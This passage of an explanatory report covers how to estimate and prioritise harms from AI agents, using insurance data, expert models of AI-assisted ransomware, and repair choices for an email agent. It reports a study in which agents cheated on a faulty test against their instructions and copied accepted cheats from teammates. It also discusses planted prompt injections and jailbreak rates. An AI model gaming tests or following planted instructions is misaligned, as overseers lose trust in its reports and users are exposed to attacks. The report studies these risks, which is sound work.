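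Agents often depend on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one provider could affect many companies at once. Agents may also read the same text, such as the instructions planted in public web pages that Anthropic has warned about.

Random sampling offers some protection. If 10,000 agents read a page whose hidden instruction works on 3% of runs, about 300 will follow it instead of all 10,000. If the runs are otherwise independent, the number will almost always be between 250 and 350. Once somebody has planted the page, the number of failures is therefore fairly easy to predict, even though it is hard to predict whether any one agent will fail. The simulation should draw the number of planted pages first, then the number of agents that read each one, and then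 the failures.

Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. The study included 17 experiments, six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Working alone, 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

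In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one persistent cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated instead of 30%.

Common causes, such as a shared provider, can make the worst years worse without changing the average number of failures. Contagion also raises the average, so multiplying a failure rate measured on single agents by the number of agents can underestimate the expected number of failures. Vaid's experiments also include a common cause, a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A company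 that put the sentence in every agent's instructions could get many failures at once without any agent copying another.

These results don't show how often cheating spreads in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so by the rule of three its cheating rate in that situation is probably below 3.6%.

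### What insurers and incident databases can supply

Insurers have the best records of what cyber incidents cost. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, sorted by causes such as phishing, malware and staff mistakes. These records can help a company estimate the cost of a leaked customer file, because that cost is likely to be similar whether an employee or an AI assistant sent the file. They are less useful for estimating how often assistants leak files, because most of the claims predate the widespread use of agents.

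Claims also leave out part of the loss. A policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit pays nothing on an $80,000 loss, and pays the same $5 million on losses of $10 million and $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues used victim counts partly for this reason. Exclusions will create another gap, because losses that insurers don't cover won't appear in their claims data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) warns that, since standard exclusions for generative AI came out in January 2026, a US company's general liability policy may not cover AI losses unless the company buys extra cover.

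Insurers whose policies don't mention AI may be covering its risks without having priced them. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and say it makes up most of insurers' exposure to agents. They also expect claims data to go out of date quickly, because the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, which is a 64-fold increase in two years. They recommend a shared incident database and suggest pricing policies partly by how well agents do in tests. They have a commercial interest in this market, since Trout works for an AI underwriting company and several co-authors work for insurers. But the advice is sensible, provided insurers combine the test results with separate estimates of exposure and loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to do this, using records of what an agent did, where a company uses it and how much the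 company's customers stand to lose.

Public incident databases cover AI more directly, but their criteria are loose. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) counts a theft as an AI incident because an AI tool reviewed a digital wallet's code and missed the flaw. The review may have given the developers false confidence, but nothing in the entry indicates that AI created the flaw or stole the money. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) reports over $600 million in losses from several thefts but doesn't estimate how much the attackers could have stolen without AI. A team could use such entries as examples of what can go wrong, but adding up their losses would not give a reliable estimate of the harm AI causes.

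Sources disagree even about typical losses. Cyentia, a cybersecurity research firm, reports that the median loss from a security incident has risen from $190,000 to nearly $3 million. In the data where the mean loss was 160 times the median, 85% of events cost less than $2 million. The two sources probably cover different periods and kinds of incident, so a company should check which incidents a database includes before using its figures. It should start its own estimate with what it knows about its systems, such as how many files the assistant can open and how much money it can move.

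### Harms that money measures poorly

Trout and colleagues describe a progression from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A court settlement assigns a monetary value to a death, but the amount depends on the law and the defendant's insurance as well as on the harm. Some losses never appear in the company's accounts. If an agent posts a false review, the seller loses sales, but the agent's operator may lose nothing. A team that simulates only its own company's costs will therefore give that failure a low priority.

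Exceedance curves work for any harm that people can count. The invented company could draw one curve for money and another for the number of customers whose files the assistant leaks. If one failure is worse on both curves, it is worse overall, and nobody has to assign a dollar value to privacy. If one failure loses more money and another exposes more people, somebody has to decide which matters more, and separate curves make that choice explicit. The company should also record whether it can undo the harm, since it can refund an overcharge but can't reverse the leak of a medical record.

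Other harms are too large for ordinary insurance. Trout and colleagues say that covering biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI would take special institutions and government support. They add that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A distribution of direct losses would leave out most of that lost output. No past claims exist for such losses, so estimates have to come largely from expert-based models of how people might misuse AI.

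## Estimating expected harm with its uncertainty

Expert-based models of misuse usually multiply four quantities that people can estimate separately:

$$E = N \times C \times p \times L$$

*E* is the expected harm in a year, *N* the number of attackers, *C* the average number of campaigns each attacker runs, *p* the chance that a campaign succeeds, and *L* the average loss from a successful campaign. The chance *p* is usually higher than the success rate per attempt. For failures that need no attacker, the number of exposures replaces *N* × *C*.

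Suppose the invented company expects four attackers a year to run five campaigns each against its assistant. If 1% of campaigns leak a file and a leak costs £50,000 on average, the expected harm is 4 × 5 × 0.01 × £50,000, or £10,000 a year.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The company doesn't know any of these four figures well. Suppose it is 90% sure that each one lies between a third of its best guess and three times its best guess. Multiplying the four lowest values gives about £123, and multiplying the four highest gives £810,000, but all four guesses are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of:

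$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

The 90% range therefore runs from about £1,100 to £90,000. The mean is about £24,000, higher than the best guess of £10,000, because the true figure could be £80,000 above that guess but can't be more than £10,000 below it. A company that only multiplies its best guesses gets the median, which is less than half the expected harm.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong expected harm when the factors are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will publish a working attack on the assistant this year.

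| | Campaigns | Chance of success | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stays secret | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Attack becomes public | 90 | 9% | 8.1 |
| Average | 50 | 5% | 4.1 |

The average number of campaigns times the average chance of success is only 2.5 leaks. At £50,000 each, the company would expect to lose £125,000 when the right figure is £205,000. The missing 1.6 leaks are the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

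$$\text{average of } XY = (\text{average of } X) \times (\text{average of } Y) + \text{covariance of } X \text{ and } Y$$

In the earlier shopping example, the attack that succeeded more often caused a smaller loss, so success rate and loss had a negative covariance, and multiplying their averages overstated the expected harm.

### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

The research organisation SaferAI published two papers in December 2025 that build such models for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and states.

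The method starts with scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of all three give 560 combinations. For the cyber study, the researchers dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change much with AI, and kept nine. These are invoice fraud by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, phishing for passwords to resell, attacks that knock services offline, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large power utilities, and espionage against an arms manufacturer.

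The next step is a baseline, an estimate of the yearly harm if attackers got no useful help from AI. For ransomware against small companies, it looks like this:

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

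An attack here is a campaign against one company, and the researchers put its chance of success at 6.4%. Multiplying the best estimates gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from splitting the attack into steps. The researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 stages, and kept the stages at which failure would end the attack. Nine mattered for the calculation, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%) and spreading through the network (65%):

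$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.064$$

Each figure is the chance of success given that the attacker has completed the previous step. A company with poor security at one step often has poor security at the next, so multiplying nine unconditional rates would make the attack look harder than it is. When an attacker can try several independent routes, the researchers calculate the chance that at least one works, as they do for repeated attempts. If trying one route rules out the others, they use only the chosen route's chance of success.

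The baseline depends on many guesses, all of which are stated. The researchers reached ten groups by starting with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder broke in through a software flaw. Their sources often counted different things. One reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for every person in the business, but it may have counted every phishing email or automated scan. The researchers instead estimated 150 attacks a year from how long the work takes and 350 from records of successful attacks, and settled on 200.

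The low and high figures for the number of groups come from multiplying several pessimistic or several optimistic assumptions, so, like the £123 and £810,000 in the company's example, they may span more than a true 90% range.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They replaced three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. But they had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the reviewer may still have been influenced by the values shown. When the team showed 85% for a step it had actually estimated at 50%, the reviewer suggested 60%.

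### From benchmark scores to changes in risk

Nobody has measured how many more ransomware groups appear when AI models improve. The researchers therefore linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that many developers can run. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to imagine a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate how many groups would attack if they had that model and how often each step would succeed.

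Some of these links are weak. The researchers linked the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might give some indication of the quality of the encryption, but they admitted that neither benchmark fits well.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For each combination of factor and task, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts worked alone, discussed their disagreements in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then revised their answers without having to agree. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round.

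The researchers combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. In this network, the benchmark scores affect the factors, and the factors determine the total harm. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves some of the covariance. If one expert expected 10 campaigns and a 1% success rate, and another expected 90 campaigns and 9%, the simulation would average the correct 4.1 successes, whereas mixing the two experts' answers would give 2.5. But this method captures only the links between one person's guesses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers.

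### What the cyber study found

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for invoice fraud by amateurs. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every benchmark task. Seven of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose scenarios where they expected AI to make a difference. Language models also supplied the estimates for all these comparisons. The table shows the results for ransomware against small companies.

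| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves all benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value nearly doubles between the rows, but the top of the first range is about 200 times its bottom, and the two ranges mostly overlap. Models have improved greatly since late 2025, so the second row is probably closer to the present.

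The researchers compared logarithms to find out which factors drove the changes, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose AI multiplied the number of attackers by 1.5, attacks per attacker by 1.1, the chance of success by 2 and the loss by 1.2. Expected harm would be about four times as high, and the higher chance of success would account for half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. In the study, no factor dominated across the scenarios, although attacks per attacker was never the largest. All four also contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one would narrow the range only a little.

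In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language models argued that unreliable AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The formula the researchers used for quantities without a natural upper limit shows why. With lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, the mean is:

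$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If a baseline range runs from 1 to 40 groups with a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. If the means of all four factors fell by the same proportion, expected harm would drop by 70%, even if nobody believed that attackers had become less dangerous. The decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI made these attacks rarer or less harmful.

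### People and language models as estimators

The researchers used language models because experts were scarce and the work was slow. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst, and had one human expert check the results for implausible values. They could compare the simulated experts directly with human experts on the ransomware scenario.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups or the size of the loss were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so estimates 70% lower for the number of groups, attacks per group and loss per attack would give a total 37 times smaller. The experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were indeed much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than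 a factor of ten.

The close agreement on probabilities is less informative than it looks because both groups saw the baseline first, and a step that already succeeds 70% of the time can't rise by more than 30 percentage points. The disagreement on quantities is more informative because those answers had no shared baseline or upper limit, but it doesn't show which group was right. The five roles also disagreed with one another less than the nine people did. This may reflect real agreement, but five roles played by one model may provide little more information than one expert answering five times.

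Some experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor at only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take other people's views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some adjusted well and others hardly at all.

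### Chance and ignorance

The range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion describes how unsure the estimators are about the average annual loss, not how much losses will vary from year to year.

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance within a process whose rates are known, as with a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the rates themselves, as with a die that may be loaded. Suppose one company knows that its AI assistant leaks a file 0.2 times a year on average. Another company thinks its assistant's rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which also averages 0.2.

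| | Rate known to be 0.2 | Rate either 0.02 or 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Average leaks per assistant per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one assistant has no leak in a year | 82% | 83% |
| Chance that 100 assistants have fewer than 10 leaks | 0.5% | 50% |
| Chance that 100 assistants have more than 30 leaks | 1.3% | About 45% |

For one assistant in one year, the two situations are almost indistinguishable. With 100 assistants of the same kind, chance largely averages out, but the second company still doesn't know its leak rate, so it should expect either about two leaks or about 38. It could find out which by testing more. The first company would learn nothing useful from more testing and can only keep money in reserve or make the assistant safer.

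At the scale of the ransomware model, uncertainty about the estimates matters far more than chance. The baseline implies 10 × 200 × 0.064, or 128 successful attacks a year. If attacks succeed independently, that number would typically vary by about 11, or 9%, by chance, while the estimators' uncertainty spans a factor of 200. But for a small company that expects a leak every five years, what happens in any one year depends mostly on chance.

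A simulation can separate uncertainty about the rates from year-to-year variation by running one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a set of rates, and the inner loop uses them to simulate many years. Each pass of the outer loop produces an exceedance curve, so the company can say, for instance, that the chance of losing more than £1 million in a year is probably about 2% but might be anywhere from 0.2% to 10%. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention this approach but use only the outer loop, to keep the model simple. Their results can support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion", but can't by themselves give the probability that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion, which requires the inner loop. They also warn that their ranges probably understate heavy-tailed losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

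### Simulating ratings

A simulation can also make a rating look better supported than it is. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score for 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities. They rate likelihood from 0 to 5 by how often each group appears in a public database of AI incidents, and impact from 1 to 5. With their default settings, the score is:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\left(1 - e^{-3 \times \text{likelihood} \times \text{impact}/25}\right) + M$$

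*M* is a weighted sum of five more ratings, for the sensitivity of the setting, regulation, technical exposure, public exposure, and the risk that remains after safeguards. In the main example, a general-purpose chatbot, *M* is 0.4375 for every vulnerability. Two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of 0 therefore still score 0.438, and no vulnerability can score above 0.79. The scheme's "Critical" band starts at 0.85 and its "Minimal" band ends at 0.30, so none of this chatbot's vulnerabilities can fall in either band.

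The formula dampens the most serious combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues say that it amplifies them. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.16 to the score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

They then simulate each score by varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way and adding a little random noise to the other five ratings. For "Adversarial AI Use Across Infrastructure Lifecycle" (likelihood 1, impact 2), the median score is 0.511 and the standard deviation is 0.013. A reader might conclude that the risk is known to within a few per cent.

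But the spread depends on the noise the researchers chose. Combining the assumed variations by the usual rule for independent errors gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 for this vulnerability, without a simulation or data on harm. Doubling the assumed variations would roughly double the spread. If another assessor rated the likelihood 4 instead of 1, the score would rise by almost eleven standard deviations, to 0.653. Varying a likelihood of 0 by 10% leaves it at 0, so the simulation treats the two vulnerabilities with that rating as impossible, although the database contains two incidents of one and three of the other.

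The ransomware simulation also returns only the uncertainty that people put into it. But its inputs are numbers of groups, attacks and dollars, so an expert can give reasons for a range, and later evidence can show that the range was wrong. The score has no unit, so no evidence about ransomware or chatbots could show that the right value was 0.6 instead of 0.511.

### The case against numbers

One objection to numerical estimates is that they look more precise than they are. A figure of $102 million a year looks exact, but it includes an assumption about how many criminals work in teams of ten. The usual reply is that a rating depends on the same guesses, but readers can't see them. To call ransomware "likely" and "major", an assessor needs some idea of how many groups there are and what they cost their victims. If the assessor's guess rose from 10 groups to 40, the estimate would quadruple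 and readers could see why, whereas the rating might not change.

This answers the objection as long as the range stays with the number, which is hard to guarantee once somebody copies the number into a summary. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using them for comparisons and rough directions. Comparing two ransomware scenarios that share an estimate of the number of criminals is safer than comparing invoice fraud with espionage, because errors in the shared estimate may cancel. The apparent fall in espionage shows that even the direction of a change can result from how an estimator fills in a range.

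The reply is weaker against the objection that experts are poorly calibrated. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. If a rating and a numerical estimate rest on the same bad guesses, both are unreliable. The nine experts were those who happened to accept the invitation, and they were estimating the effects of AI models that didn't yet exist.

Numerical estimates can at least be checked against other data. The ransomware baseline implies that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. The researchers think roughly 3,000 people are in the business, which would put total ransoms at about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The match is encouraging but partial, because it depends on the researchers' own guess of 3,000 people, errors in the factors may cancel out, and ransoms are only about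 a fifth of the estimated loss.

Checking the estimated effect of AI is harder. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before running experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, and to look for predicted trends in security companies' records. For example, one of their models predicts a visible rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They note that AI and crime both change quickly, so it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of capability.

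The objection about missing scenarios also applies. The method gives zero probability to any route to harm that nobody thought of, and the nine scenarios leave out entirely new kinds of attack. A list of ratings has the same gaps, but people don't add up the ratings and present the sum as the total risk. Other simplifications raise the estimates. The models leave out defenders who respond with AI, and they assume every attacker has full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities.

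Measured jailbreak rates could help correct that last assumption. If *q* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and both groups of attackers are otherwise alike, expected harm is:

$$E = (1-q) \times E_{\text{without AI}} + q \times E_{\text{with AI}}$$

If harm is $100 million a year without AI and $300 million with it, and *q* is 25%, the estimate is $150 million a year. Here *q* should be the rate at which whole campaigns against the safeguards succeed, which is close to 100% if an equally capable model is free to download and modify.

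The most practical objection is the time this method takes. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and few companies could spend that long on every fault in their AI systems. But two people could do a smaller version in an afternoon by writing down ranges for the four factors of a leak and multiplying them with a short program. They would lose the nine-step breakdown and the discussion among specialists, and they would probably make their ranges too narrow. The company could still compare their estimate with the number of leaks it next counts.

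## Deciding what to fix first

Estimates of expected harm can completely change which faults a team repairs. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that handles its email. The testers report four faults, and the company has time to repair two before the next release.

| Finding | Measured rate | Occasions a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: injection that always works on 5% of tasks and never on the rest | 5% of attempts | 200 campaigns | $20,000 |
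| B: injection that works equally often on every task | 0.8% of attempts | 200 campaigns | $20,000 |
| C: agent sends a contract to the wrong person, with no attacker | 1 in 100,000 runs | 2 million runs | $50,000 |
| D: theft of the customer database | No success in 300 tests | 5 campaigns | $20 million |

A and B are the two attacks whose ranking reversed as the number of attempts grew. A campaign using either attack causes at most one loss.

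The company rates likelihood per attempt or run as 1 for under 0.1%, 2 for 0.1% to 1%, and 3 for 1% to 10%. It rates impact as 3 for losses of $10,000 to $100,000 and 5 for losses above $1 million.

| Finding | Score | Expected yearly harm, one attempt per campaign | Expected yearly harm, 100 attempts per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 3 = 9 | $0.20 million | $0.2 million |
| B | 2 × 3 = 6 | $0.03 million | $2.2 million |
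| D | 1 × 5 = 5 | $0.17 million | $13.4 million |
| C | 1 × 3 = 3 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

If the company follows the scores, it repairs A and B. If each repair removes its fault completely and attackers try once per campaign, this averts $0.23 million in losses a year, whereas repairing A and C would avert $1.2 million. If attackers make 100 attempts per campaign, repairing A and B averts $2.4 million, whereas repairing B and D would avert $15.6 million.

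C scores lowest because the company rated it per run and ignored the 2 million runs a year. Rating every finding by its yearly frequency would correct that, but the company would still need to know how many attempts attackers make. The best pair to fix is A and C if attackers make one attempt per campaign, C and D if they make two to 35, and B and D if they make 36 or more. A company that doesn't know how persistent its attackers are could reasonably choose C and D, even though they have the two lowest scores. Fixing them averts $1.17 million with one attempt and $14.4 million with 100, which is close to the best result in both cases.

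### How far to trust the estimate for D

Nobody has seen D succeed, so its estimate depends partly on what the company assumed before testing. The figures in the table start from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for the success rate, a common default when little is known. Each failed test adds 1 to the second parameter, so 300 failures give Beta(0.5, 300.5), with an average of 0.5/301, or 0.17%. The chance that at least one of *k* further attempts succeeds is:

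$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{300.5+j}{301+j}$$

For 100 attempts, this probability is 13.4%. With five campaigns a year and a $20 million loss from each successful one, the expected loss is $13.4 million a year. The calculation resembles SABER's, but here the Beta curve describes uncertainty about a single success rate instead of differences between tasks. If D worked only on certain tasks, as A does, extra attempts would help the attacker less.

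D's rank depends on this prior. A uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely, would raise the estimate for 100 attempts to $24.9 million. A Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior would lower it to $1.4 million, placing D behind B. That prior gives a 70% chance, before any testing, that the success rate is below 0.1%, while the default Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives only 2%. The default may well be too pessimistic for an agent whose developer has already trained it to resist such attacks. The company should record which prior it used and, where possible, base it on how often similar attacks succeeded against similar agents.

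Scoring D doesn't avoid the problem. An assessor who uses the observed rate of zero gives D a likelihood of 1 and a score of 5, while one who uses the average of 0.17% gives it a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10, which moves it from third place to first. The two assessors would give the kind of opposite ratings that Cox warned about, from the same test results.

### When to test instead of repairing

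More testing could settle the matter more cheaply than a repair. If the company ran 2,700 more tests and none succeeded, D's expected harm at 100 attempts per campaign would fall from $13.4 million to about $1.6 million. Under the default prior, there is a 32% chance that none would succeed.

More tests are worth paying for only if the results could change a decision. With 100 attempts per campaign, B and D would still be the best pair to fix after 3,000 clean tests, and C would overtake D only after about 4,900. But suppose the only sure repair for D is to cut the agent off from the database, at a cost of $4 million a year in lost work. The company should do this on the present estimate, which puts the loss from D at $13.4 million. After 3,000 clean tests it should leave D alone, because the repair would cost $4 million to avert a loss of $1.6 million. The tests therefore have a 32% chance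 of saving $2.4 million, which is worth about $750,000 on average. At $10 a test, they would cost $27,000.

This assumes that the new tests are independent and resemble what real attackers would try. Leaving D open during testing also adds about $37,000 a day in expected harm. If even one test succeeded, the estimate after 3,000 tests would be about $4.8 million, so the company should go ahead with the repair.

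The company could also check its logs to see how often attackers try again. If it thought one attempt and 100 attempts were equally likely, its best choice would be B and D, which would avert $7.9 million a year on average. If it knew the number of attempts before choosing, the average would be $8.4 million. Knowing would be worth up to $0.5 million a year, and reading logs costs far less than that.

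### Choosing repairs instead of ranking faults

Real repairs differ in cost and rarely remove a fault completely. A better basis for the queue is the harm that each repair averts per unit of cost:

$$\frac{\text{expected harm before} - \text{expected harm after}}{\text{cost of the repair}}$$

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts per campaign. A new filter would take six weeks to build and halve B's success rate per attempt, preventing $0.89 million of harm a year. A check on recipients' addresses would take two weeks and stop 90% of C's errors, preventing $0.9 million of harm a year. B causes more than twice as much harm as C, but the check prevents three times as much harm per week of work as the filter.

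Ranking repairs by harm averted per week of work can mislead when some repairs take up much of the available time. If a team has ten weeks, a three-week repair that averts $0.6 million has a better ratio than a ten-week repair that averts $1.5 million, but starting with the smaller repair leaves too little time for the larger one. If the list is short, the team can compare the total harm averted by every set of repairs that fits in the available time.

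Expected harm may also be the wrong measure for losses that would ruin the company. A company with $10 million in reserves might require that its chance of losing more than that in a year stays below 1%. A and B can each cost at most $4 million a year, and C would need more than 200 errors, instead of the usual 20, to exceed the reserves. A single theft under D would exceed them. On the default prior, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 0.8% if attackers try once per campaign, 1.6% if they try twice, and 39% if they try 100 times. Even after 3,000 clean tests, the chance with 100 attempts would be 7%, and getting it below 1% would take about 25,000 clean tests. Such a company should first find the cheapest way to meet its limit, perhaps by restricting how many records the agent can open, and then spend what remains on the repairs with the best ratio.

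Scoring each finding separately makes it easy to overlook repairs that address several faults at once. For example, the company could require a person's approval before the agent sends anything outside. Suppose this stopped 95% of the losses from A, B and D. Together with a complete repair of C, it would avert $1.4 million a year with one attempt per campaign and $16.0 million with 100, more than any two separate repairs in either case. But reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests a day may start approving requests without reading them. With 100 attempts, the combination loses its advantage over two separate repairs if reviewers stop less than about 92% of the losses, so the company should test the reviewers as well as the agent.

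### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces scores with a few questions whose answers lead to an action. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) developed it with different decision trees for different roles, such as suppliers deciding whether to write a fix and deployers deciding whether to install one. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes four priorities for both roles, ranging from "defer" to "immediate". An "immediate" priority can mean pausing normal operations.

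In its own version, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has published a way to do so, whether attackers could automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control, and how much it would affect essential services and the public. The 36 combinations of answers lead to four outcomes, from "Track" (fix it in the usual update) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). A flaw reaches "Act" only if attackers are already exploiting it.

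One of CISA's definitions covers attacks that work only some of the time. An attack counts as giving partial control if it offers a "low stochastic opportunity for total control", meaning that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. If an attack like B led to total control, it would therefore count as partial where a company blocks senders after three suspicious emails, and as total where an attacker can send a thousand. This handles repeated attempts more sensibly than CVSS does, although the choice between partial and total changes the outcome in only seven of 18 cases.

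OWASP is preparing an SSVC method for AI agents to accompany its scores. An unfinished draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, bases priority on exploitation, how much freedom the agent has, and how far the damage could spread. Suppose somebody has published attacks A and B, the email agent counts as a "specialist" with freedom in a limited area, and only D's damage is "critical". The draft table then gives D the second-highest priority, "out-of-cycle". A and B are "scheduled", and so is C if the team enters it as a flaw that nobody exploits and whose damage is contained.

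D therefore comes first, and the other three tie. CERT/CC says that teams can deal with flaws of equal priority in any order. With 100 attempts per campaign, fixing D and any one of the others averts at least $13.6 million, far more than fixing A and B. With one attempt, fixing D and one other averts between $0.2 million and $1.2 million, depending on which tied finding the team picks.

The tree does better than the scores in this example mainly because it gives more weight to severe damage. The draft has no input for a success rate or a number of attempts, so B would get the same priority if it worked 80% of the time. CISA's guide also has no "unknown" option and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption, which would hide how little anyone knows about D. Mansour Bahar and Wazan add that people may answer the questions inconsistently, and that the trees may fit poorly when one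 organisation has several roles. This second problem could affect a company that both trains a model and runs agents on it.

### Forecasts that learn from outcomes

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will detect attempts to exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association behind CVSS, publishes new values every day. Unlike a likelihood rating, an EPSS value is a forecast that people can check a month later.

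Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They studied 192,035 flaws that had a CVE identifier, a standard public reference number. Security companies' sensors around the world recorded the days on which somebody tried to exploit each flaw, giving 6.4 million observations over six and a half years. The sensors recorded attempts against only 6.4% of the flaws. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 1,477 features of each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published code to exploit it.

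Jacobs and colleagues tested the forecasts on exploitation in December 2022.

| Rule for choosing repairs | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, with the same number of repairs | About 15% | 90.4% |

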